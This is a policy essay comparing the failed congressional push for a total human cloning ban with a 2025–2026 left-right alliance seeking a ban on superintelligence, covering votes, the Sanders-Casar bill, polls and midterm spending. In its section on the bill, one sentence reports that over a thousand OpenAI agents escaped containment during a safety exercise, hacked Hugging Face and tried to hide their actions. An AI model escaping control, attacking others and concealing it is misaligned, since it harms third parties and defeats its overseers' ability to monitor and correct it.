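To clone a mammal, scientists remove the nucleus of an egg and replace it with the nucleus of a body cell, such as a skin cell. If the egg starts dividing, it becomes an embryo with almost the same DNA as the donor of the body cell. In reproductive cloning, a doctor would transfer this embryo to a woman's uterus so that she could have a baby. In research cloning, which its supporters call therapeutic cloning, scientists grow the embryo in a laboratory for a few days and then extract its stem cells, which destroys the embryo. Stem cells can develop into many kinds of tissue. Researchers hoped to use them to repair a patient's heart or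 spinal cord, with less risk of rejection because the cells would carry the patient's own DNA.

A total ban would make it a crime to create a cloned embryo, while a partial ban would only make it a crime to start a pregnancy with one. The total ban defined human cloning to include producing a human organism "at any stage of development", and set a penalty of up to ten years in prison. It also barred Americans from importing any treatment derived from a cloned embryo. The definitions in Sanders and Casar's bill could cause a similar dispute over scope.

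### Who wanted a total ban

Religious conservatives wanted a total ban because they regarded an embryo as a human life and thought it wrong to create one in order to destroy it. Left-wing critics of biotechnology feared that companies would pay women to risk their health by supplying eggs, and would eventually sell children designed to order.

The best known of these critics was Jeremy Rifkin, who had campaigned against genetic engineering for more than 20 years. In January 2002 he published a statement supporting a total ban. Its signers, listed in Foundation on Economic Trends' *Anti-Cloning Initiative* (2021), include the writer Naomi Klein, the historian Howard Zinn and the director of the Abortion Access Project. Rifkin and William Kristol, the editor of the conservative *Weekly Standard*, also wrote a newspaper article together against cloning, according to Reason's *Anti-Cloning Disinformation?*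 In The Nation's *Fusion Biopolitics*, Rifkin admitted that neither side was entirely comfortable with the alliance. In Congress, Bernie Sanders and Tom DeLay, a very conservative Republican leader from Texas, both voted for the total ban and against the partial one.

The left half of this alliance was weak. The American Prospect contacted signers of Rifkin's statement within months and reported in *Sins of Petition* that several were backing away from it. Zinn regretted signing because he "didn't really know the issues". The political scientist Benjamin Barber couldn't remember signing. Three others had switched to a different petition, which asked for a moratorium on research cloning instead of a permanent ban. One of them, the feminist health advocate Judy Norsigian, had already called for a five-year moratorium in August 2001, according to National Journal. Friends of the Earth and Greenpeace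 had joined the campaign against embryo cloning, but the Sierra Club, Planned Parenthood and the National Organization for Women had not.

The magazine's reporter clearly disliked the petition, but the signers' own words are hard to dismiss. Many had agreed with a general complaint about biotechnology companies and hadn't noticed that the bill would send medical researchers to prison.

### The House votes

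| House vote | Republicans in favor | Democrats in favor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2001, total ban | 200 of 219 | 63 of 206 | Passed 265–162 |
| February 2003, partial ban | 23 of 218 | 151 of 186 | Lost 174–231 |
| February 2003, total ban | 198 of 214 | 42 of 181 | Passed 241–155 |

The party figures for the first vote come from Beliefnet's *House Votes to Ban Human Cloning* (2001), and those for the others come from ProPublica's *House Vote 37* and *House Vote 39*. Independents, including Sanders, account for the small differences in the totals.

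The House could have passed the total ban without Rifkin's allies. The Washington Examiner's *Strange Clonefellows* counts 21 members who voted for the ban in 2001 despite mostly supporting abortion rights. If all 21 had switched sides, the ban would still have passed 244 to 183. Most of the votes for it came from Republicans, and the Republican president, George W. Bush, supported the bill.

In 2001 the House had also rejected a partial ban, by 178 to 249, shortly before it passed the total one (Congressional Record, 2001).

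| Votes in July 2001 | Members |
|---|---|
| For the total ban only | 245 |
| For the partial ban only | 158 |
| For both | 20 |
| For neither | 4 |

All but four of the 427 members who voted supported at least one ban. Ron Paul and Marcy Kaptur were among the four. But 158 of the 178 who supported the partial ban then voted against the total one, when the only alternative left was no law.

### Three options in the Senate

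The Senate had the same three options. Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, sponsored the total ban. Dianne Feinstein, a California Democrat, and Edward Kennedy sponsored the partial ban. In June 2002 the Senate was split about evenly between the two bills, with roughly a dozen members undecided, and either bill needed 60 votes, according to California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon*.

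Both sides opposed reproductive cloning, but many supporters of the total ban thought that banning only that, and leaving research for later, would be worse than no law, because it would officially permit scientists to create embryos as long as they destroyed them. They also thought a partial ban would be impossible to enforce, since a doctor could secretly implant an embryo from any laboratory that had a supply. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, answered in the House that this argument amounted to rejecting a law because some people might break it, and that by the same reasoning Congress would have to ban petri dishes. Supporters of research preferred no law to one that might block a treatment for Parkinson's disease or diabetes.

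Suppose that 100 senators rank the three options as follows.

| Senators | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | Total ban | No law | Partial ban |
| 6 | Total ban | Partial ban | No law |
| 44 | Partial ban | No law | Total ban |
| 6 | Partial ban | Total ban | No law |

Every senator's first choice is one of the two bans. Against no law, the total ban gets 56 votes, from the 50 senators who like it best and the 6 on the other side who would accept it. The partial ban also gets 56 against no law. Either bill would pass if it needed only a simple majority, but neither can get the required 60 votes, so the Senate passes no law.

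The numbers are invented, but six is a reasonable guess for how many senators who favored a partial ban would have accepted a total one. In the House, 20 of the 178 members who supported the partial ban, or about one in nine, voted for the total ban after the partial one failed. The same share of 50 senators is about six.

It's harder to say how many supporters of a total ban would have accepted a partial one, because in 2001 and 2003 the House voted on the partial ban first, when those supporters could still hope for the total one. ProPublica's *House Vote 439* records that in 2007 the House, by then under Democratic control, rejected another cloning ban, which Democrats supported 190 to 31 and Republicans opposed 182 to 14. Those party totals suggest it was a partial ban. If so, most Republicans preferred no law to a partial ban even when no total ban was on offer.

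The order of the votes also mattered. Senators willing to compromise have a reason to hold out for their first choice until it loses, so the bill that comes up last gets their votes. With ten such senators on each side instead of six, the last bill would reach 60 votes and win. Tom Daschle, the Democratic majority leader, wanted to vote on Brownback's bill first and the partial ban last. Brownback refused, fearing that his supporters would then vote for the partial ban just to pass something. He offered to accept Daschle's order if senators could amend the partial ban, but Daschle said no. The Senate moved on to other business without voting on either bill.

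Daschle's control of the floor can't fully explain why the total ban stalled. Republicans won the Senate that November, and the ban stalled there again after the House passed it in 2003.

### Why a moratorium did not break the deadlock

A temporary halt to research cloning looked like a natural compromise, and many left-wing critics of cloning preferred it to a permanent ban. In July 2002 the President's Council on Bioethics, which Bush had set up, recommended a four-year moratorium by 10 votes to 7. Johnson and Williams (2006), in *Human Cloning*, report that nine of the council's 17 voting members had supported regulated research cloning only weeks earlier. Two of the nine had no ethical objection to the research but switched to the moratorium to allow more time for discussion. Introducing a third option had turned a narrow majority for research into a majority for postponing it.

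Brownback suggested a two-year moratorium in the Senate. According to BioWorld (2002), a federation of biological research societies replied that it would be immoral to delay research that might help so many people. For researchers, a moratorium would have the same immediate effect as a ban, and they had little assurance that Congress would let it end.

### The United Nations declaration

Diplomats at the United Nations had a similar disagreement. In December 2001 the General Assembly set up a committee to consider a treaty against reproductive cloning (United Nations, *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*, 2002). The United States and more than 60 allies wanted the treaty to ban research cloning as well. Baptist Press reported that members agreed on preventing the birth of a clone, but some governments would not give up research cloning.

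The General Assembly gave up on a treaty and adopted a declaration on March 8, 2005, by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. Another 36 members were absent, according to The Washington Times (2005), so fewer than half of the 191 members voted for it. The declaration asks governments to ban all forms of human cloning insofar as they conflict with "human dignity and the protection of human life". It isn't binding, and a government that permits research cloning could argue that its research is compatible with both. Bush applauded the declaration. Supporters of a total ban won the vote on scope, but they gave up a binding treaty to do so.

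### What held cloning back without a federal ban

Nobody has shown that a cloned human baby has been born. Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a religious sect, announced such a birth in December 2002 but never produced the genetic tests it had promised.

State laws were partly responsible. Johnson and Williams count 13 states that prohibited reproductive cloning as of April 2006. Six of them also prohibited research cloning, while California and New Jersey expressly allowed it. A doctor who wanted to clone a person could still have gone abroad or to one of the 37 states without a ban.

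Federal funding rules applied nationwide, but only to research that used public money. Since 1996 Congress had barred the health department from paying for research that creates or destroys human embryos, and in 1997 President Bill Clinton forbade all federal funding of human cloning. The Food and Drug Administration also claimed that creating a cloned person required its permission. Some legal scholars doubted that a cloned embryo was a "drug" the agency could regulate, but its claim may have had some effect. The agency investigated a Clonaid laboratory in West Virginia in April 2001, and the laboratory closed soon afterward.

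Scientists' own rules probably mattered more to the people best able to clone a human. In January 2002 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, called for a legal ban on reproductive cloning but supported research cloning. Harvard researchers spent more than two and a half years getting approval from eight boards and committees at five institutions to clone embryos for research. One condition was that they not attempt reproductive cloning. A scientist who broke that condition would have risked their career, and most colleagues would have condemned the result.

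The technique also worked badly. The researchers who cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996 got one lamb from 277 attempts, and cloned animals often developed abnormally. The first cloned human embryos, which an American company announced in November 2001, stopped growing at six cells or fewer. A South Korean team's celebrated claim to have obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos turned out to be fraudulent.

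Technical difficulty has since become a weaker explanation. Scientists in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys with the same basic method. By then there was less demand for research cloning, because scientists had turned human skin cells into cells much like embryonic stem cells in 2007. Reproductive cloning was never in much demand, since infertile couples have other ways to have children, and no established industry depended on it.

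### Did the campaign fail?

The campaign for a total ban failed in Congress, and research cloning remained legal in most of the country. The left-right alliance also weakened, as some of its signers on the left backed away within months. Sanders was an exception and voted for the total ban again in 2003.

But human reproductive cloning, which almost everyone wanted to prevent, has not happened. The coalition deserves little of the credit. The funding rules came before it, scientists had their own reasons to reject reproductive cloning, and the technique was difficult for reasons unrelated to politics. At most, the campaign may have encouraged states to pass laws and scientists to be more careful.

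The coalition's refusal to compromise looks less damaging because these other restraints held. If they had been weaker, a partial ban could have been important, because it would have given prosecutors a clear federal law to use against the first clinic that tried to clone a person. Supporters of the total ban would answer that this law would also have given Congress's approval to creating embryos for research, which they considered as serious a wrong as the birth of a clone.

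## The alliance against superintelligence from 2025 to December 2026

The ban on superintelligence, like the cloning bans, would outlaw a technology before anyone has it. The people who now want the ban first came together to stop a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. House Republicans put the moratorium into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's main budget package, in the spring of 2025. The House passed the package before many people had noticed the provision. Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for the bill and later said she hadn't known the moratorium was there.

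### The defeat of the moratorium on state laws

The moratorium's opponents ranged from Bernie Sanders and Ed Markey, a liberal Democrat from Massachusetts, to Greene and Steve Bannon, according to Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*. Union leaders and religious conservatives joined them. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, and 16 other governors wrote to congressional leaders that they supported the budget bill but not the moratorium. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that it would undo a child-protection law her legislature had just passed. Paxton wanted only light regulation of AI, but she could work with people who wanted much more because they were all asking Congress not to stop states from regulating it.

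The budget bill needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where Republicans held 53 seats, so they could lose three votes and still pass the moratorium with the vice president's tie-breaking vote. Josh Hawley of Missouri, Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin all rebelled. Ted Cruz, who strongly supported the moratorium, then negotiated a compromise with Marsha Blackburn that would have shortened it to five years and added some exemptions. Bannon and others complained to Blackburn's office, and the deal collapsed that night. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell instead proposed removing the moratorium, and on July 1, 2025, the Senate agreed by 99 to 1.

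Senators agreed less than the vote suggests. The moratorium had clearly lost by then, and even Cruz voted to remove it. Later that year, Republican leaders looked for a way to put preemption into the annual defense bill, but gave up. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though an order can't override state laws as an act of Congress can. In 2026 Cruz was still working on preemption with the White House and said he still thought they would "get there", according to SAN's *Populists on the left and right see AI as a threat*.

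### From a single sentence to 34 principles

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific consensus that it could be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. Members of both wings signed, including Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck on the right and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser, on the left. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed.

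The two conditions probably made the statement easier to sign, because people could support it whether they expected scientists to solve the safety problem in ten years or never to solve it. The statement left open who would enforce the prohibition and how.

The institute also helped coordinate the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 4, 2026, which had 34 principles. One repeated the October demand for a prohibition. Others called for labels on AI-generated content, a ban on legal personhood for AI systems, and criminal liability for executives whose products cause serious harm. AFP's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) lists Bannon, Beck and the Congress of Christian Leaders among the signatories, along with Public Citizen, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and Ralph Nader.

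On paper, this made the alliance more than a single-issue coalition. But signers can back away, as several did from the 2002 cloning petition. Bannon's support looks firmer than theirs did, because he had already helped defeat the moratorium and went on to campaign for limits through September 2026. The institute was also spending $8 million on advertisements in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina.

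### The Sanders-Casar bill

Sanders announced in early September 2026 that he would introduce a bill to ban superintelligence. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* called him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban. He unveiled the bill on September 23 with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Their ban would be permanent, whereas the October statement's prohibition would end once its two conditions were met.

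The bill's definition of superintelligence covers AI that can match people across a broad range of tasks, AI that someone could easily modify to do so, and AI that can disempower humanity. It counts overthrowing or undermining the US government as disempowerment.

The word "match" makes the ban much broader than news reports suggested. They described the bill as banning AI that exceeds human ability, but the summary by Sanders and Casar says "match or exceed". On the day Sanders announced the ban, OpenAI released a model called Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence, which commonly means AI that roughly equals people. If Brockman was right, Astra could be illegal under the sponsors' wording but legal under the wording in the news. The clause about modification widens the definition further, since a company could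 break the law by building a model that lacks a prohibited capability if its customers could easily add it.

The bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, or modify its own functions. The ban may cover some existing systems. More than a thousand OpenAI agents had recently escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the company Hugging Face and tried to hide what they were doing.

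The bill would pause development of other advanced AI until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, a company would have to submit its plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The department would monitor these systems and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI.

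People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", the summary's term for what is usually the dissolution of a company. The United States would also seek international agreements and use export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, opposed a mandatory American pause without such an agreement.

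### Who has and hasn't endorsed the bill

No Republican sponsored the bill when Sanders and Casar unveiled it, and none is known to have joined since. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in the Republican Congress. The bill will expire in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

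Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit that had helped publicize conservative objections to AI, did not endorse it. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, who helped organize Tea Party protests in 2009, said Sanders and Casar deserved credit for taking superintelligence seriously, but that "a more measured approach is necessary to get this right."

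Steinhauser didn't say in his statement which provisions went too far. Three weeks earlier he had called for Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, to reach an "enforceable, verifiable" agreement to end the AI race, so he didn't oppose strong limits in general. He may have objected to the bill's scope, to a new federal department, or to the United States pausing first, and each objection would require a different compromise.

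### What Republicans have proposed instead

Hawley has introduced several AI bills with Democrats. The closest to a ban is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which he and Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut proposed in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced systems to submit them to an Energy Department testing program before release or pay at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to recommend to Congress a permanent oversight system.

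His other bills deal with narrower harms. One would ban AI companions for minors. Another would let people sue companies that train AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without permission. A third, with Mark Warner of Virginia, would make large companies report layoffs caused by AI.

Bannon has mostly sought action from the president. In May 2026 he and more than 60 other Trump allies signed a letter urging Trump to require testing and government approval of the most powerful AI systems before release. The conservative group Humans First organized the letter. Cruz's SANDBOX Act would instead let AI companies apply for waivers from existing federal regulations.

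Hawley's testing bill, the Humans First letter and the Sanders-Casar bill all include government review of powerful models before release. This is the most specific remedy both wings have put in writing, and Dario Amodei has proposed something similar for the leading laboratories. A government could still approve a superintelligence that passed its tests, so the remedy is not a ban.

### Trump's statements from September to November

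Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" on September 14. The following week, at the United Nations, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He also said that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was far ahead of China. In October he announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

He was less consistent about milder regulation. Reuters reported that in early November he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that someone had to manage AI's "bad elements" carefully, but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

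This gives Republicans a clear party cue against a ban, because a president who wants to win a race to superintelligence can hardly support prohibiting it. The cue on testing is much less clear, so a Republican senator could vote for some safety requirements and still claim to agree with the president.

Democratic leaders have not given voters a comparable signal in favor of a ban. In September, *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) described Democrats as having no unified position. Governors Wes Moore of Maryland and Gavin Newsom of California, both possible presidential candidates, were promoting their own regulatory plans. Ro Khanna, a progressive House Democrat from California, wanted an agreement with China on inspections and safety standards.

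### What voters in each party want

In the best recent polls, supporters of both parties are worried about AI, but Democrats are more willing to slow it down. The figures below come from Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*; Landymore (2026), *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*; and Pew Research Center (2026).

| Opinion | Pollster, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
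|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September | 76% | 54% |
| There is at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity | Politico, September | 70% | 60% |
| Development should pause | Politico, September | 58% | 44% |
| Development should continue because of its benefits | Politico, September | 28% | 40% |
| It is important for the United States to lead in AI | Pew, June | 34% | 54% |

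(Politico compared people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 with people who voted for Trump, so its columns don't match party membership exactly.)

None of these questions was about banning superintelligence. The closest was about a pause, which 48 percent of all adults in the Politico poll supported. In the same month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four choices about the pace of development. Only 30 percent chose to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47 percent chose to slow down. Some people who would choose a pause over continuing evidently prefer a milder option when they have one. In the cloning debate, a third option also drew people away from their earlier position.

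The wording of questions about China matters just as much. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development that would keep the country ahead of rivals such as China. The question didn't mention that careful development might make the United States lose its lead. Politico's question included that risk, and *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reported that the public was split over whether to accept it. Trump's voters put more weight on keeping the lead. But *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) found in April 2026 that most voters wanted stricter regulation even if China might take the lead. People may find "stricter regulation" easier to accept than "slowing down", even when both carry the same risk of falling behind China.

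Republicans and Democrats agree more on other goals. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, with similar shares in both parties. People in both parties also oppose data centers. Republicans opposed having one in their own community by 52 percent to 18, and even Trump's strongest supporters opposed it by 42 to 25, according to UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026).

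### Which party voters trust on AI

Polls taken within a few weeks of each other disagreed about which party had the advantage.

| Poll | Result |
|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena, published September 15 | Republicans 42%, Democrats 40% |
| Rasmussen, September 16–20 | "Significant advantage" for Democrats |
| AP-NORC, September 24–28 | Democrats 23%, Republicans 21%, neither 39% |
| Navigator, October 1–5 | Small advantage for Democrats |

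The first result is from Rothschild, the second from Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* and the last from Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026).

The first and third polls conflict less than they seem to, because both leads are only two points, which is within the margin of error. In the first, 82 percent of voters picked a party, but in the third, people could say that they trusted neither party or both equally, and more than half did. Rasmussen's finding does conflict with the first poll. The two pollsters may have reached different kinds of voters, or opinion may have moved in a week of heavy news about AI.

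Party supporters' answers are more informative. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans said their own party would handle AI better, and roughly three in ten in each party said neither would. If AI had become one party's issue, that party's supporters would probably trust it more than this. Trump's rating on AI is much worse than his party's, with 67 percent of adults disapproving of how he has handled it.

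### The midterm elections

The November 2026 midterms were the first general election in which groups on several sides of the AI debate spent heavily. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, counts $72.3 million spent by political committees focused on AI. About $28 million came from the industry's side and $44 million from groups that want more regulation.

The largest safety network, Public First, supported candidates from both parties. Gage names four Democrats it backed in House races, all of whom won. She also names five Republicans, of whom only Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska won. The network ended up with fewer Republican allies in Congress than it had tried to elect. The losses don't show that voters punished Republicans for favoring AI safety, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and a Republican in a close race was likely to lose whatever their position on AI.

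The results are also weak evidence of how much support a ban has. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind the Public First network, and Amodei opposes a ban. Candidates could accept the network's help without promising to ban anything.

Two other groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, came closer to attempting partisan capture. They wanted to make AI companies' money a political liability and, in Gage's description, to make Democrats the party that stands up to the industry. Gage credits them with defeating 11 of 11 targets, but both groups targeted Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so they opposed ten different candidates, nine of them Republicans. All ten lost, though the Democratic wave again makes it hard to tell whether the groups' spending mattered. The industry's main network, Leading the Future, lost all three competitive races it entered.

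Local votes on data centers depend less on the parties' national fortunes. Voters in ten states sided against the industry on 40 of 41 measures, and nearly half the measures were in Ohio. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota. Some voters may have been thinking about powerful AI, but opponents in the UMass poll also gave reasons such as water and land use, local disruption and electricity bills. Someone with all of these objections could be satisfied if the company built the data center somewhere else.

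### How parties talk about AI in 33 parliaments

Evidence from other countries suggests that right-wing populist opposition to AI is unusual. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026) draws on 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments, including the US Congress, between January 2023 and April 2026. Chueri and Törnberg used a language model to find 5,317 speeches about AI and work, and to record whether each described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both. On 538 speeches that a person had also coded, the model identified the relevant ones with 98 percent accuracy.

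Among speeches with a clear view of AI, about nine in ten from radical-left parties described it as a threat to workers. The radical right sounded like the mainstream right, with 80 to 86 percent of speeches from these parties presenting AI as an opportunity and around a third mentioning a threat (some did both). The radical right mostly wanted governments to invest in AI and encourage its adoption, while the radical left mostly wanted to regulate or restrict it. Chueri and Törnberg found the radical right's position notable because earlier research had linked voting for the radical right with the risk of losing work to automation.

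Parties in opposition were also more likely than governing parties to describe AI as a threat and to favor regulation. The difference remained after Chueri and Törnberg accounted for ideology, country and year. It may help explain why Democrats currently seem keener on regulation than Republicans, although the study can't show that entering government changes a party's position.

The study is about jobs, and nationalists who welcome AI in factories might still oppose a machine that no government can control. It also ended five months before the arguments of September 2026. Even so, it suggests that Bannon has few counterparts among the radical-right parties in other countries' parliaments.

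### The five tests in December 2026

The alliance passes the membership test if its demand is stricter limits on AI, since Bannon and Sanders were still making that demand together in September. It does less well if the demand is a ban on superintelligence. Prominent conservatives signed the October 2025 statement, but the known political support for Sanders and Casar's bill has come from the left, and Bannon's most detailed request to Trump was for testing and approval.

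Voters in both parties want the government to keep AI under human control, and a small majority of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. But only 44 percent of Trump's voters favored a pause in the Politico poll. This test has no clear result until pollsters ask both parties' supporters about a superintelligence ban, defining it and stating its downsides.

Legislators from both parties voted together to remove the moratorium in 2025, and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill shows that some also agree on mandatory testing. The superintelligence ban has no known Republican sponsor, so it does not yet have this kind of bipartisan support. Greene, one of the moratorium's loudest Republican critics in the House, left Congress in January 2026.

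The ban has not passed, so there is nothing to enforce. The alliance's one clear success in Congress was keeping federal law unchanged, which required no new agency and no agreed definition of superintelligence.

The alliance's durability is mostly untested. Republicans in Congress defied the White House over the moratorium, but that was a dispute within their party about state laws. Since September, Trump has publicly treated superintelligence as a race to win, and Democratic leaders have not yet united behind a ban. The demand for a ban has therefore faced at most about three months of party conflict.

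## Do the precedents predict that the alliance will split?

Party conflict over a superintelligence ban is so recent that the nine earlier cases, most of which lasted years, are the natural place to look for a forecast. The table shows where each case stood when it ended, or in late 2026 if it hasn't ended.

| Case | Agreed remedy | Concrete beneficiaries | President | Task and venue | Membership | Voters | Legislators | Passage | Enforcement |
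|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Net neutrality | At first | Websites | Democrats for, Trump against | Enact; FCC, Congress | No | Yes | No | Some states | Unclear |
| Nuclear freeze | Yes | Few | Reagan against | Enact; Congress | Faded | Yes | Partly | No | – |
| Bank bailouts, Fed audit | Only an audit | Few | Obama against a full audit | Block, then enact; Congress | Partly | Unknown | Partly | One audit | Yes |
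| Big Tech antitrust | On wording, not meaning | Smaller tech companies | Biden and Trump both sued | Enact; Congress | Yes | Unknown | Yes | No | – |
| TikTok | Yes | Few | Biden for, Trump delayed it | Enact; Congress | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| GMO labeling | Until 2016 | Organic companies | Obama signed weaker law | Enact; states, Congress | Split | Yes | No | Briefly, in Vermont | Briefly |
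| Surveillance reform | Yes | No particular group | Mostly against | Both; Congress | Yes | Varies | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Right to repair | Yes | Farmers, repair shops | Biden and Trump for | Enact; states | Yes | Probably | Yes | 13 states | Weak |
| Human cloning | On a ban, not its scope | None | Bush for a total ban | Enact; Congress | Weakened | Unknown | Partly | Some states | Unclear |

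(The last five columns are the tests of survival. A dash means there was no law to enforce.)

No single column separates the coalitions that lasted from the others. The surveillance reform coalition has lasted without a particular group of beneficiaries, while the GMO labeling coalition split even though it had an agreed remedy and companies that stood to profit. The campaign for a superintelligence ban has no agreed remedy and few concrete beneficiaries, faces a hostile president, and needs Congress to pass a law. The closest precedents are probably the nuclear freeze and the cloning ban, although freeze supporters had agreed on a text and President Bush wanted to ban cloning.

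### The argument for a split

The argument for a split has three premises. Left-right coalitions lose a wing once party leaders take opposite sides. Party leaders are now taking opposite sides on superintelligence. A ban needs lasting majorities, enforcement and the agreement of other countries, which a campaign backed by only one wing is unlikely to get.

Surveillance reform is the best evidence against the claim that these coalitions lose a wing. About 20 House Republicans held out against Trump in 2026, and many House Democrats defied Obama in 2013. Net neutrality, the usual example in favor of the claim, is weaker support than it appears because most Republicans in Congress opposed it from the start. TikTok fits the claim better, since Trump's change of position probably led some Republican voters to stop supporting a ban.

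Some people who want limits on AI think the danger of partisanship is exaggerated. On the forum LessWrong, garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, argues that embracing a popular issue makes a politician look better without making the issue look worse. Trump backed down on tariffs under intense partisan criticism, for example, and conservatives who dislike Sanders praised him online for opposing Flock's surveillance cameras. The tariff example shows that partisan criticism can make a president abandon an unpopular policy, but not that Republican legislators would stay in a campaign that Democrats lead, and a ban would very likely need some of their votes.

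It is unclear whether leaders are taking opposite sides. Trump and Speaker Mike Johnson clearly oppose a ban. Johnson told CNN in September that a moratorium would let China overtake the United States, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026). It is harder to say who leads the other side. According to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), Democrats distrust the AI labs but are split over whether to shut down AI development. After the midterms, *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) predicted that the party would fracture under pressure to deliver results, because so many different kinds of Democrats had won.

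Republicans aren't united either. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was working with Amy Klobuchar on a plan to make companies test for catastrophic risks and report them, as Basu reported. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said Amodei's warning had convinced him that development must slow down. (A pro-AI group spent about $1 million supporting Rogers anyway, and he lost, according to Gage.)

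If Thune and the Democratic leaders settle on testing, people who want a ban will be at odds with the leaders of both parties, as opponents of the bank bailout were in 2008. That could give the alliance's left and right wings a reason to stay together.

The premise about majorities, enforcement and foreign agreement is the most secure of the three. The Fulcrum's *Can Coalitions Built on Opposition Still Govern?* gives two examples of how much harder it is to enact a law than to oppose something. Republicans campaigned against the Affordable Care Act for seven years and won the House, Senate and presidency, but could not agree on a replacement in 2017. Democrats won all three in 2020 and then passed only a fraction of their Build Back Better agenda. In both cases a single party had leaders who could reward loyalty, whereas Sanders and Bannon have no common party or leaders who could do so.

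But this premise is about whether the alliance can win. Surveillance reformers have mostly lost since 2013 and are still together, so a ban could fail for years without the alliance splitting. The cloning case is also an objection, since nobody is known to have cloned a baby even though there is no federal ban. A law may not be the only route either, as garrison suggests that Trump may be the only person who could bring about a pause by himself. That would favor Bannon's approach of lobbying the president, but the TikTok orders show how much that approach depends on the president's continued interest.

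### The argument for endurance

People who expect the alliance to last can reply that voters in both parties share the worry, that neither party is identified with the issue, that new incidents keep drawing attention back to it, and that local fights give people something concrete to defend.

Voters' worry about AI is real, but it may not decide many votes. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that less than 0.5 percent of voters in a *New York Times*/Siena poll named AI or data centers as the most important issue in their choice. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 percent called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor. The first poll let people name any issue and the second asked about AI directly, so both results can be true. A Republican senator who votes against a popular limit on AI has little to fear from voters who bring up AI only when asked.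 The nuclear freeze movement had the same problem in 1984, when millions of its supporters almost certainly voted for Reagan.

The claim that neither party owns the issue was stronger in September than it is now. At that time, *‘Smart Republicans Are Terrified’* (Winsor, 2026) could still describe the role of standing up to Big Tech and shaping AI's future as unclaimed. Seven weeks later, *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that 21 possible Democratic presidential candidates had nearly quadrupled their mentions of technology on X since the start of the year. A group that advocates tech regulation commissioned the count, which includes posts about phones in schools, so it is poor evidence of support for a ban. It does suggest that Democrats expect to benefit politically from the subject. The nuclear freeze went from a bipartisan resolution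 to the Democratic platform in a little over two years.

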